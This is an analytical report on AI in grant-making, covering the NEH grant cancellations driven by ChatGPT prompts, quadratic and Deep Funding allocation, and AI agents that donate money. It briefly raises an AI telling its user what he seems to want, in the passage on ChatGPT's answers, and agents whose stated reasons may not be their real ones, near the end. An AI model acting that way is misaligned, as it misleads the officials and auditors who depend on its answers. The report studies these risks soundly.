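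Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, describe nearly the opposite problem. Only about 5 per cent of the proposals they discuss now fall below a 70 per cent quality threshold, compared with about 20 per cent in earlier years. They argue that, because of AI, how well a proposal reads is now a poor sign of the science in it, so choosing among many excellent-looking proposals resembles a lottery. They suggest that funders might as well use real lotteries. Both accounts could be true if AI improves proposals' scores without improving the ideas in them.

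Applicants' use of AI to write proposals would most weaken screens that rely on text alone. Weak projects would look better, while a researcher who wrote her own slightly awkward proposal might look worse. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health, and tended to resemble ideas that had already received funding. The institutes prohibit reviewers from using generative AI, so this is mainly evidence about human judgement. It does not prove that the writing won the grants, since successful research groups may use AI more. But a model trained on past scores also scores familiar work higher. If applicants write with one model and funders screen with another, unconventional projects could be disadvantaged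 at both stages.

Without an automated screen, a funder may restrict who can apply rather than read every application carefully. Civil Society's *Funder closes online applications and says AI has ‘ruined the process’* (2026) reports that the GC Gibson Charitable Trust, which manages a £16 million fund in Britain, has stopped taking online applications because it received too many. It now finds recipients through its trustees' contacts and a database of previous applicants, and says on its website that charities it has never funded should not get in touch. A new charity would have a better chance with an imperfect screen than with a trust that will not consider it.

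### Pilots that leave more to people

Most funders have been more cautious than "la Caixa". DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, finds that most prohibit AI in scientific triage, the first sorting of proposals by merit, but several use it for administrative matching, which pairs applications with suitable reviewers and checks for conflicts of interest. Funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway have used such systems, and *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, includes a case study from Switzerland. A bad match can still harm an applicant, although a specialist reads the proposal.

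UKRI is also testing triage, but with its own staff, who may reject applications without sending them to reviewers. The trial began in October 2026 as one of eight measures to speed up decisions. Staff triage avoids the technical problems of a language model, but it still raises the question of appeal, because rejected applicants miss the specialists' review. UKRI could learn more from the trial if it sent some of the rejected applications to reviewers anyway.

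ARPA-H, an American government agency for health research, uses language models to organise and summarise the short outlines that applicants submit first. *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* covers a pilot in a programme to develop AI agents for heart patients, and *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* covers a second pilot. Human experts remain responsible for every decision. This protects applicants only if the experts also read the outlines, because an expert who reads only a summary will not know if it omits a project's one unusual feature.

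Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science research, has tried AI alongside its usual review. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* explains that funders may receive from five to more than 100 proposals for each award, and that most applicants are rejected, sometimes after a long wait. Stanford Impact Labs' reviewers saw the AI's reports before they settled the final shortlist. By contrast, the "la Caixa" checkers start with the algorithm's decision and choose whether to overrule it. A parallel test saves no work at first, but a funder that records its reviewers' opinions before showing them the AI's reports can measure how often the reports change their minds.

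MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs, found AI most reliable for simple questions, such as whether an application contained the required parts or concerned the right region. Less experienced reviewers made more consistent decisions with its help, while experienced ones used it selectively. The added consistency is welcome if the less experienced reviewers had been making careless mistakes, but less so if they agreed only because they all followed the AI. Checking completeness is probably the safest use, since an applicant can easily prove that her budget was attached.

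### Taking a complaint somewhere

Reviewers can also bring AI into grant review outside official pilots by using a chatbot privately. Wellcome, a large British health charity, prohibits its reviewers from putting any content from confidential applications into generative AI tools. Wellcome, UKRI and five other British organisations also share a common position, set out in Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* (2023), which they revised in June 2026. Individual funders may depart from it if they say so openly. These rules are hard to enforce because an applicant usually sees only the finished review.

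A Polish company that had applied for EU innovation funding complained that outside experts had used AI tools, making its evaluation unfair. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry, The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation* reports. She asked the European Commission and its funding agency what rules apply to evaluators and whether they must disclose their use of AI. She also plans to inspect documents that the company could not have obtained on suspicion alone.

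The Estonian Research Council told universities that it planned to try AI in evaluating applications. Before the test, Moora replied with a list of what the council had not explained. In ERR News' *Prorector*, she points out that human experts declare their conflicts of interest and put their reputations at risk. She asks how an applicant could show in administrative proceedings that there had been an error of judgement if an AI assessment influenced the decision. She also wants the council to check how unconventional ideas fare and to explain whether outside companies would process unpublished research.

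The Croatian Science Foundation's complaints commission read many disputed reviews together, which gave it an advantage over any single applicant. It reported a justified suspicion that some reviewers had used AI to write them. It also concluded that the foundation had too rarely used its power to reject inadequate reviews and commission new ones. An applicant whose proposal was removed by the "la Caixa" screen would have no review to dispute and no comparable commission to complain to.

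## The ChatGPT-assisted cancellation of American humanities grants

In early April 2025, American officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, awarded to scholars, museums and archives, and used ChatGPT to produce many of the reasons. Some recipients had already arranged a year's leave from their jobs to do the work, unlike the applicants whom the "la Caixa" screen rejects. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the officials had violated the Constitution and had no legal power to cancel the grants. The lead case is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

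### The process Congress set

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Congress created it in 1965 and wrote much of the approval process into law. The chair awards the grants, but normally must hear from the National Council on the Humanities before approving or refusing an application. The council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens with a record in the field. In practice, outside experts review a proposal first, then staff make recommendations before the council meets. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time.

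The law covers ending a grant in much less detail. If a recipient substantially fails to do what the grant was for, the chair can, for example, count that against the recipient's future applications. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about 20 years, could recall only a couple of terminations, and in those cases the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

Congress also told the agency to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, such as projects about minorities, tribes, inner cities and rural areas, and to pay special attention to underrepresented scholars and institutions.

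### Three weeks in March

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. They passed the list to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body Trump had set up to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered a grant before.

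Fox had already run his own keyword search. His list of "Detection Codes" included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and he sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then took grants that the staff had rated not applicable and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. His spreadsheet of descriptions and answers has 1,162 rows. Fox began each prompt with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no and an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites.

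ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old tapes of Boston Pops concerts because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because recognising their service fit "the principles of DEI". It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans".

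The Boston answer looks like a mistake, but the wording of the question made it more likely. Almost any public project shares somebody's culture, and because the question included the words "at all", even the faintest connection was enough for a yes. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted a yes. That is possible, although the West Texas answer shows that it did not always give him one. A more accurate model would not have solved the legal problem, because some of the strongest evidence against the government came from answers that correctly identified a project as being about Black or Jewish history.

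Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings, and the resulting lists marked 1,057 grants as DEI. A "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, including roughly 420 without a DEI label, and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. The spared grants were mostly for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. ChatGPT therefore probably affected the recorded reasons for cancellation more than the number of grants spared. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), 97 per cent of the agency's active grants had been cancelled by 3 April, 22 days after DOGE first met the agency's leaders.

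### Who made the final choice

The decision formally belonged to Michael McDonald, the acting chair. Nobody told him how Fox had produced the reasons, and he later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. On 31 March, Fox told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald. On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox that a project should continue if the stated reason showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

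DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald testified in the lawsuit that he had been "the final decider". But he could not explain why some grants were kept while similar ones were cut, and McMahon did not accept his account.

Nobody involved was in a position to provide proper human review. McDonald could recognise a bad reason for cancelling a grant but could not stop the cancellation, and Fox and Cavanaugh, who could, had read only a few lines about each project.

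The letters did not mention any recipient's work. One version said the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notice. A historian who received it could not have told from it that a chatbot had labelled her project, so she could not have disputed the label. She was in much the same position as the disabled people in Idaho whose budgets fell without explanation.

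### The grounds of the ruling

The court's simplest ground was that Congress gave the power over these grants to the chair, and no statute gave any of it to DOGE. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that Congress had not created DOGE and that the body only gave advice, in order to exempt it from freedom-of-information requests. McMahon reasoned that an adviser does not overrule the head of an agency. Trump's own orders also left decisions about grants to agency heads.

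The free-speech ground depends on whether the government or the grantee is speaking. A government that pays for its own message can choose its content, so a health department may fund leaflets in favour of vaccination and none against it. The NEH pays scholars to express their own views, as stated in its grant terms. In such a programme, officials may not withdraw money because they dislike a viewpoint, and McMahon found that officials had done this to the 1,057 grants labelled DEI.

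McMahon also found that officials had punished recipients for a perceived political association by singling out "Biden Grants". She relied partly on McDonald's evidence that the aim was "a clean slate". This finding matters most for the roughly 420 grants without a DEI label. It seems more open to challenge, since winning a grant in 2023 is weak evidence of anyone's politics, and a new administration might review recent awards simply because they still have unspent money.

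Equal protection, the third ground, forbids the government to classify people by race or religion without a compelling reason, and sets a somewhat lower bar for classifying them by sex. Fox's keywords named such groups, and in hundreds of cases a grant's connection to one of them was the only reason ChatGPT gave for its answer. It labelled a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the American Civil War, as DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox testified that he agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race". The government asked the court to require only a rational basis for the cancellations, such as reducing waste. McMahon replied that the cancellations failed even that test, because the race of a film's subjects does not measure waste.

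One objection to this third ground is that Fox and ChatGPT sorted projects by subject. A white historian could have lost a grant for a book about slavery, and it is less obvious that the government classified her by race. The court treated sorting by subject as equivalent to sorting by race. An appeal court might disagree, but the free-speech finding would survive because it does not depend on anyone's race.

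The plaintiffs had also claimed that the officials acted arbitrarily, in breach of a law that requires agencies to give reasoned explanations for their actions. McMahon did not decide that claim because it would not have won the recipients anything more, and because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about cancelled grants. The ruling therefore does not settle whether asking a chatbot about a few lines of text is too careless a way to end a grant. A court would have to consider that question if an authorised chair used the same method with a lawful criterion, such as whether recipients had met the terms of their grants.

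### Responsibility for ChatGPT's answers

The government's lawyers suggested that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and said that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI could offer the same excuse. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion. Fox had then copied the answers into his lists word for word. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with a yes from ChatGPT. Fox defended particular answers when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him about them.

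Under her ruling, a classification produced by AI becomes the government's own once officials adopt it in an official action. This resolves one version of Bovens's problem of many hands, because the recipients did not have to show how ChatGPT had produced an answer or whether OpenAI shared the blame.

Officials will be harder to hold responsible when nobody has written down the objectionable criterion. The plaintiffs in the humanities grants case could point to explicit references to race in the keywords and answers. Suppose instead that an agency asks a model which grants are poor value, and the model gives low ratings to most projects on Black history without saying why. The ratings would still count as the agency's own, but recipients would probably have to prove that the agency meant to discriminate, and an official who had asked only about value could truthfully deny it.

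### The government's case

The government did not dispute that it had ended grants because of their perceived connection with DEI. It argued that a new administration may set its own priorities, and cited a 1983 opinion in which Justice William Rehnquist called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise its programmes. Federal rules also let agencies end awards that no longer serve their priorities, to the extent the law allows. Nobody has a constitutional right to a subsidy, and voters who elect a president on a promise to cut certain spending can fairly expect him to try. The government said that DOGE advised the acting chair, who made the decisions, and that ChatGPT only brought out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

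McMahon accepted much of this for future grants. A new administration may prefer other kinds of scholarship when it awards new grants, as long as it follows the law that governs the agency. She objected to withdrawing grants already awarded for reasons that Congress had never adopted. Rehnquist had also limited his remark to agencies that stay "within the bounds established by Congress", a condition the government left out. The argument from democracy applies to Congress as well, since its members are also elected. Congress had told the NEH to value many of the subjects that DOGE treated as suspect, and the administration could have asked Congress to change the law.

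The claim that ChatGPT supplied only context is harder to accept, because Fox and Cavanaugh had little information beyond its answers, the staff ratings, and the descriptions Fox had pasted into it.

### The lawsuit as an audit

The recipients learned how DOGE had chosen their grants only because they and their professional associations sued.

| Date | What the recipients could see |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A standard letter that cited the president's agenda |
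| After the lawsuits of May 2025 | 27 documents, which the government presented as the record of the decision and which did not say how anyone had chosen the grants |
| After a court ruling in December 2025 | About 3,700 more documents, including emails and spreadsheets, and testimony under oath from Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson |
| March 2026 | The plaintiffs' public account of this evidence, which the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) announced |
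| May 2026 | The judgment, 13 months after the cancellations |

The new evidence changed the outcome. In 2025 McMahon had found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on their free speech claim but had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The record then contained little about what DOGE had done. Once she had the emails and testimony, she ruled for them on that second claim without a trial. This fits Stewart's survey of legal challenges to algorithms, in which challengers without evidence seldom won.

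Fox's use of ChatGPT made the investigation easier in one respect, because his spreadsheet preserved a question and an answer for each project, and lawyers could ask him under oath whether he agreed with the answers. If he and Cavanaugh had skimmed the descriptions and decided for themselves, they might have left few written reasons. An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny might conclude that it should keep fewer records. Some officials had used Signal, a messaging app, and set their messages to delete automatically. McMahon criticised this but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

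A lawsuit has weaknesses as an audit. The examples in the judgment are telling, but each side chose what to emphasise, so they cannot show how often ChatGPT was wrong. An auditor would have drawn, say, 200 answers at random and asked scholars to check them against the full applications. A lawsuit also needs plaintiffs who can sustain it. The Modern Language Association, one of the groups that sued, has more than 20,000 members, and a lone writer with a summer stipend could hardly have sustained the case. But the court had powers most auditors lack. It ordered officials to produce their emails and voided all the cancellations at once, whereas a successful appeal against Robodebt cancelled only one person's debt.

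### Money and the agency after the ruling

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters, notify every affected recipient and stop using the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but she did not order it to pay anyone. The government had argued that the whole dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money due from the government but cannot hear free-speech claims. McMahon kept the case because the plaintiffs had asked her to void an unlawful decision rather than award them money. As a result, a recipient whom the agency still does not pay may have to sue again in the Court of Federal Claims.

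The ruling also came too late for some projects to go ahead as planned. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had won $60,000 to write about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She alleged that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave for the project. Her grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, so it would have ended a week before the judgment. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, never received the last $10,000 of his grant, due in July 2025.

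The plaintiffs had also sued over damage to the agency itself, including closed programmes and staff cuts. McMahon dismissed those claims in 2025, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Her final order can revive cancelled grants but does not restore the staff who would administer them. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that it was unclear on the evening of the ruling whether the government would appeal.

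### *Thakur v. Trump*

The government did take a related case to the Supreme Court. In *Thakur v. Trump*, six University of California researchers sued on behalf of colleagues who had lost grants from the NEH, the National Science Foundation and other agencies. Officials had searched applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' lawyers, the cancelled projects included "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity". A language model would probably have classified this project as unrelated to DEI, although ChatGPT did label a project involving the Boston Pops as DEI.

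Neither method accounts for why a word appears in an application. CalMatters also describes a $36 million dementia grant that the National Institutes of Health cancelled for its focus on diversity, which the first Trump administration had required of applicants. The agency restored the money shortly after the article appeared, much faster than a court could have acted.

The California researchers won relief sooner than the plaintiffs in New York. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered the agencies to reinstate the grants while the case continued. CalMatters reports that nearly all of the more than $900 million in cancelled University of California grants came back after a series of court orders. Supreme Court orders in other cases then made such claims harder to bring. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump’s plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026) explains that those orders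 led the appeals court to limit *Thakur* to free speech when it ruled for the researchers in May 2026.

On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, without comment or dissent. The refusal leaves Lin's order in force but does not mean the justices agree with it. The order is preliminary, since the lower courts have found only that the cancellations probably violated the right to free speech. Other courts do not have to reach the same result, but Claudia Polsky, a lawyer for the researchers, expects them to find it "quite persuasive". Professors at California State University brought a similar case in October.

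The Los Angeles Times values the grants at stake at about $150 million, while CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* gives the government's figure of about $59 million. The smaller figure covers only the money remaining on the grants, which may explain the difference. The government was more worried about precedent, and Solicitor General D. John Sauer argued that the appeals court's view of free speech could limit federal control over "vast sums" of public money. The Daily Beast's *Supreme Court Deals Trump Humiliating Blow in DEI Crusade* quotes a Justice Department statement saying it would continue to fight the order.

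## AI agents and formulas that give money away

The officials who cancelled the American humanities grants copied a chatbot's answers into their lists, but they sent the letters themselves. Some donors have gone further and let a formula, a contest between AI models or an AI agent decide who gets their money. Most of them work in cryptocurrency, where software can send a payment without a bank. The oldest formula has distributed millions of dollars, but most of the other systems have distributed very little.

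### Quadratic funding

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform mainly for open-source software, uses quadratic funding to divide money from companies and foundations among projects. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed the rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. It adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the sum. Ten gifts of $1 earn a project $100, because the roots add up to 10, while a single gift of $10 earns only $10.

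The rule is meant for projects that help many people, such as free software. These projects get too little money when each donor considers only her own benefit. Once ten people have given $1 each, one more cent from any of them adds about ten cents to the project's total. A donor should therefore keep giving until an extra dollar of funding is worth only 10 cents to her. When all ten have reached that point, the extra dollar is worth $1 to them together, which is what it costs.

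Gitcoin cannot pay whatever the formula produces, because each round has a fixed pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000. It subtracts the donations from each project's total and scales the remainder to fit the pool (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025, *Fair Decisions through Plurality*). The subtraction leaves $90 for the project with ten small gifts and nothing for the project with one large gift. Five recent rounds distributed more than $8 million, partly by methods other than this formula, according to Owocki (2026), in *Gitcoin Grants Rounds GG20-GG24*.

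Donors have a lot of influence under this arrangement. The platform Giveth reports that in two rounds it ran in October 2025, about 1,300 people gave $36,657, and their donations determined how $300,000 from other sources was shared out. Each dollar they gave directed about $8 of that money.

### Why fake donors break the formula

Suppose two projects each have ten donors who give $1 apiece, so the projects split a $1,000 pool equally. The owner of one project then opens ten fake accounts and gives $1 from each.

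| | Honest project | Project with ten fake donors |
|---|---|---|
| Donors counted | 10 | 20 |
| Formula's total | $100 | $400 |
| Total minus donations | $90 | $380 |
| Share of the pool | $191 | $809 |

The owner spends $10, which comes straight back to her project, and takes $309 from the other one.

Buterin and his co-authors saw this danger from the start. In their example, a sponsor can afford only a tenth of what the formula awards, and a woman who poses as 20 donors still doubles her money. The example understates her gain, because their budgeted version of the formula also passes on nine-tenths of the donations themselves. If she gave $20, she would receive $58, not $40. They write that if nobody can control fraud, quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground", and they recommend identity checks, audits of small groups that receive a lot, and heavy penalties.

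Real donors who know one another cause a milder form of the problem. Miller and colleagues prove that the formula overpays a project when its donors give partly for one another's sake. They interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds, and six said the formula favoured the most popular projects too heavily. One said donors picked names they recognised because they had no time to read every description.

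The researchers designed a replacement that groups donors by the projects they support. A project receives more when groups with few members in common back it, and less when its donors all give to the same projects. Managers used the new formula, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds that followed, which together gave away about $4 million.

One manager pointed out that the new formula also penalises people who reach the same conclusion independently. It treats ten experts who study every project and choose the same five the same as ten friends doing one another a favour. All eight managers still thought it distributed money better than the old formula, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

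### Excluded donors and excluded projects

Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) describes the checks for the October rounds. The organisers matched a donation only if it was worth more than $1 and the donor had a high enough score from an identity-checking service. They then applied the new formula, published a spreadsheet of results and allowed five days for comments before paying anyone.

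During those five days, a founder of Recon, a software project, asked why it had come fifth by money raised but only 28th by matching funds. An organiser replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had qualified, and that four of the nine came from people who had given to nothing else. Unlike K.C. in Idaho and Buhle Sibya in South Africa, the founder got a specific answer while the money was still there. But the person who answered him had helped run the round, and the donors whose gifts did not count had no part in the exchange.

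A project that is refused entry can appeal. Gitcoin's *Appeal Process*, a guide for people who run rounds, describes an appeal as a chance to supply more information and adds, "It is not about a wrong decision". South Africa's grant tribunal had the opposite fault, since it could check whether a decision was wrong but could not accept new evidence. An applicant may need both to challenge the decision and to supply new evidence.

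Applicants can also have trouble finding the right person to ask. In *Dspyt and EVM Explorer Rejected in AAVE & GHO Round Without Feedback*, DSPYT describes being refused by a round that the cryptocurrency lender Aave was running on Gitcoin's software. The project received no reasons, and the link to Aave's chat group did not work. Gitcoin said that it had no control over Aave's decisions. After the complaint appeared on Gitcoin's public forum, someone there contacted Aave, which called the refusal an oversight and accepted the project. A less confident applicant might not have complained publicly.

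### Deep Funding

A project's popularity is a poor guide to its usefulness. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain and an inventor of quadratic funding, proposed Deep Funding to apply expert judgement on a large scale. Ethereum relies on thousands of pieces of free software. In *AI Agents and Public Goods*, Owocki (2026) counts more than 40,000 links between them, far too many for a jury to assess.

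Jurors therefore compare a sample of pairs, saying which project is more valuable to Ethereum and by how much. Anyone can enter an AI model that gives every project a share of the money. If a juror says that project A is worth three times as much as project B, a model that gives A 6 per cent and B 2 per cent fits her answer. The models that best fit the jurors' answers then set the shares, including those for projects no juror has looked at. Deep Funding's jurors choose between models that other people have built, whereas each participant in Pittsburgh's food charity experiment had their own model.

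Buterin put up $250,000, with $170,000 for projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for the best open-source models. Almost a third of the budget was for the people building the models. In the trial, experts made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects, and model builders submitted 30 entries. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' update, reports that the winning model's predictions divided the funds, but it also calls the next round the first to distribute money, so it is unclear how much the projects received in the trial.

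The jury's judgements were a shaky standard for the models to meet. The blogger kronosapiens (2025) analysed 611 of them. When exactly two jurors had compared the same pair, they agreed 89 per cent of the time about minor components, which vary widely in importance, but only 63 per cent of the time about Ethereum's main projects. Chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement.

Jurors also had trouble saying how much better one project was than another. One rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for programmers. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg calculates that Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding when he combined this answer with the rest of the data. The juror may not have intended that result, and the software did not warn of it.

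Niemerg built a new voting app that shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI model's suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries, which helped them with projects they barely knew. The suggestions are riskier, because the jury is supposed to be the standard for judging the models. If jurors lean towards a model's suggestion, similar models will score well whether or not the suggestion was right. He could have measured this effect by hiding the suggestion from half of the jurors.

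### The $350,000 round

The next Deep Funding round had $350,000 for 98 projects and their components. The organisers used the trial's winning model to select 80 of 201 new candidates for entry, and removed 27 more by hand. One applicant, Grow the Pie, had divided its code into three parts, none of which scored highly enough alone to qualify. The organisers recognise this as a fault, but their update describes no appeal for the 121 candidates the model left out.

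A prediction market then sets each project's share of the money. Traders, many of them using AI models, bet on how valuable the jury will find each project, and the market price becomes the project's share. If Ethereum's main program had a price of 10 per cent, it would receive $35,000. If a separate market attributed 80 per cent of that value to the program's own work, it would keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 to the software it depends on. Anyone who inflates a project's price should lose money once the jury's answers come out, which deters cheating better than the loss of reputation does.

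By the time of the update, trades totalled only about $1,500, so the shares probably stayed close to the opening prices, which the winning model had also set. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* notes that jurors had judged the components of only 18 of the 98 projects, so evidence about components was also thin. The organisers were waiting for a later funding round to finish before settling the market and fixing the final shares.

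People still hold a good deal of power in this system. A committee of three decides which jurors' answers count. Two members belong to a guild whose projects are competing for the money, and the third helps run the round. The organisers call this a stopgap, admit that the committee "holds significant power" and have asked for advice on its design. They also entered their own software as one of the 98 projects. According to Gitcoin's *About This Round*, an evaluator's judgement may override the market if there are signs of manipulation. A project that thinks its share is unfair could therefore complain to these people, but it has no independent forum.

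### Agents that read evidence and pay

Giveth has tested an AI agent that distributes money itself. A donor gives to a "Cause", a bundle of 5 to 50 verified projects, and the agent periodically divides the pooled gifts among the projects it finds most active and effective. Because the agent can only choose among verified projects, the harm from a bad decision is limited. Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025) reports that the first funding round for Causes attracted $4,596 from 232 donors, an average of about $20 each, alongside a matching pool of $40,000.

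On the crowdfunding site zooidfund, people in need and groups that help them post campaigns. Donors' own AI agents read the campaigns, choose which to support and pay their creators directly in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The platform doesn't verify the campaigns' claims or hold the money, and it can't reverse payments. A donor can approve each gift or give the agent standing instructions, such as to review campaigns every Tuesday and send $50 if one has good enough evidence. The first agents to donate there belonged to the platform's founder, so the site has been more of an experiment than a source of aid so far.

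The case for letting AI agents donate is that an agent can read a hundred pages of medical and property records before giving $5, which no human donor would do. But an agent can open those records only if it has given at least $10 in the past 30 days, so it must base its first gifts on the campaigns' own descriptions. After that, it pays a cent for each request. The platform intends these charges to stop people from harvesting private documents in bulk, yet an agent could fetch the evidence for 1,000 campaigns for $20, including the $10 in donations. A sick person who deletes the hospital letters she uploaded cannot recall copies that have already been made.

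An agent also needs evidence in a form it can process. The founder, who posts as alex n, worries about a "machine-legibility privilege", in which money goes to whoever leaves the best digital trail. A family whose papers burned with their house would need help but have a weak campaign, because they would have few records to support it.

### Funds that nobody can change

*AI & Autonomous Funding* (Owocki, 2026) describes Revnets, pools of money that follow rules written into software at their creation. After launch, a Revnet has no owner or governing body, and nobody can change its settings. Its fixed rules can run indefinitely without AI.

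Such a fund benefits recipients because no later manager can divert the money or favour a friend, and everyone can read the rule before relying on it. By contrast, the income limit for the South African grant changed twice, and Idaho cut its budgets by letter. But the insurer that refused Malawi could correct its mistake about maize only because its members could amend the policy. An unchangeable fund with a similar mistake in its rule would refuse Malawi after every drought. The founders could reduce this danger by starting with a small fund that has an end date, then correcting the rule in the next one.

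### Who answers for an agent's payment

Suppose a donor's AI agent sends $50 to a man who lied about having a sick child. He committed fraud and owes the money back, but the donor may know only the address of his digital wallet. She cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. The platform warned her that it does not verify campaigns, and the model's developer did not choose the recipient. In practice she bears the loss, which is tolerable when the money is her own and she understood the risk. ClawHub, a site that distributes the zooidfund software, advises donors to approve payments by hand at first, set spending limits and keep only the intended amount in the agent's wallet.

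A charity's trustees are in a different position because they hold money for others. In England and Wales, the Trustee Act 2000 lets the trustees of a charitable trust appoint agents to carry out decisions the trustees have made, and to raise or invest money. The Act does not include choosing grant recipients among the tasks they can delegate, though a charity's governing document may permit more. The trustees of the imagined heating foundation could argue that they made the decision when they set the criteria, and that their program only carries it out. That argument would be much weaker if they had told an AI agent to help whoever seemed most deserving.

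The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, advised in 2024 that trustees remain responsible for their charity's decisions and should not leave them to AI alone. Trustees can follow this advice and still have an agent prepare a shortlist, provided they look at more than its summaries. If an agent paid a fraudster without this check, the trustees would have to explain themselves to the Commission, and could have to repay the charity if they had been careless. Blaming the model would not help them, as with ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants.

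A person whose campaign an agent turns down gets less information than the donor. Zooidfund publishes an agent's reasons for each gift, but the agent does not have to record its reasons for rejecting a campaign. Someone whose campaign gets nothing therefore sees no explanation, and may not know that an agent read the page. A private donor doesn't owe them one, but a charity could require its agent to record every campaign it considered and rejected.

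Such a log would be useful, but its payment record would show only that a certain sum went from one wallet to another at a certain time, not that the recipient was ill. The agent's written reasons may not be the ones that determined its choice, but an auditor could test them with the kind of rerun that Stewart proposes. If the agent's stated reason for choosing a campaign is a doctor's letter, and it makes the same choice without the letter, that reason is doubtful. The auditor would need the same version of the model, its instructions and the documents it used, so the operator has to save those too.

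### When many agents agree

In an informal test in May 2026, ten versions of seven language models from four companies answered the question, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" All ten recommended cost-effective health programmes in poor countries, and eight put them first. Many of the answers drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Other people who asked models the same question, including Chinese models, got similar answers.

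The result depends partly on the prompt's wording. Effective altruism had less influence on the answers when a woman who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities asked free versions of three of the chatbots what they would "do with" some money. It had no visible influence when one model was given a prompt from a parent moved by a hospital visit. The chatbots in the test were also advising a stranger with no stated preferences, and an agent with detailed instructions from its owner may choose quite differently.

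Agreement among AI agents that is harmless when they give advice could do damage when they make the payments. Suppose 1,000 donors have $100 each, and 30 of them would choose to give theirs to hospices, for a total of $3,000. If all 1,000 instead use agents that rank hospices fifth and give everything to the top-ranked cause, the hospices get nothing, even though every agent rates them a good cause. A charity could also lose most of its donors in one week because a new version of a popular model ranked it slightly lower.

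If the agents' shared view of where to give is right, their money does more good than it otherwise would, and health programmes in poor countries could use far more than they get. But if the agents all make the same mistake, no one would correct it. Human donors make different mistakes from one another, so a cause that most of them overlook can usually find a few supporters. Agents on zooidfund can read one another's reasons, which might help them notice a neglected campaign. It might also lead them to treat an earlier gift as proof of honesty, in which case one convincing fraud could collect money from all of them.

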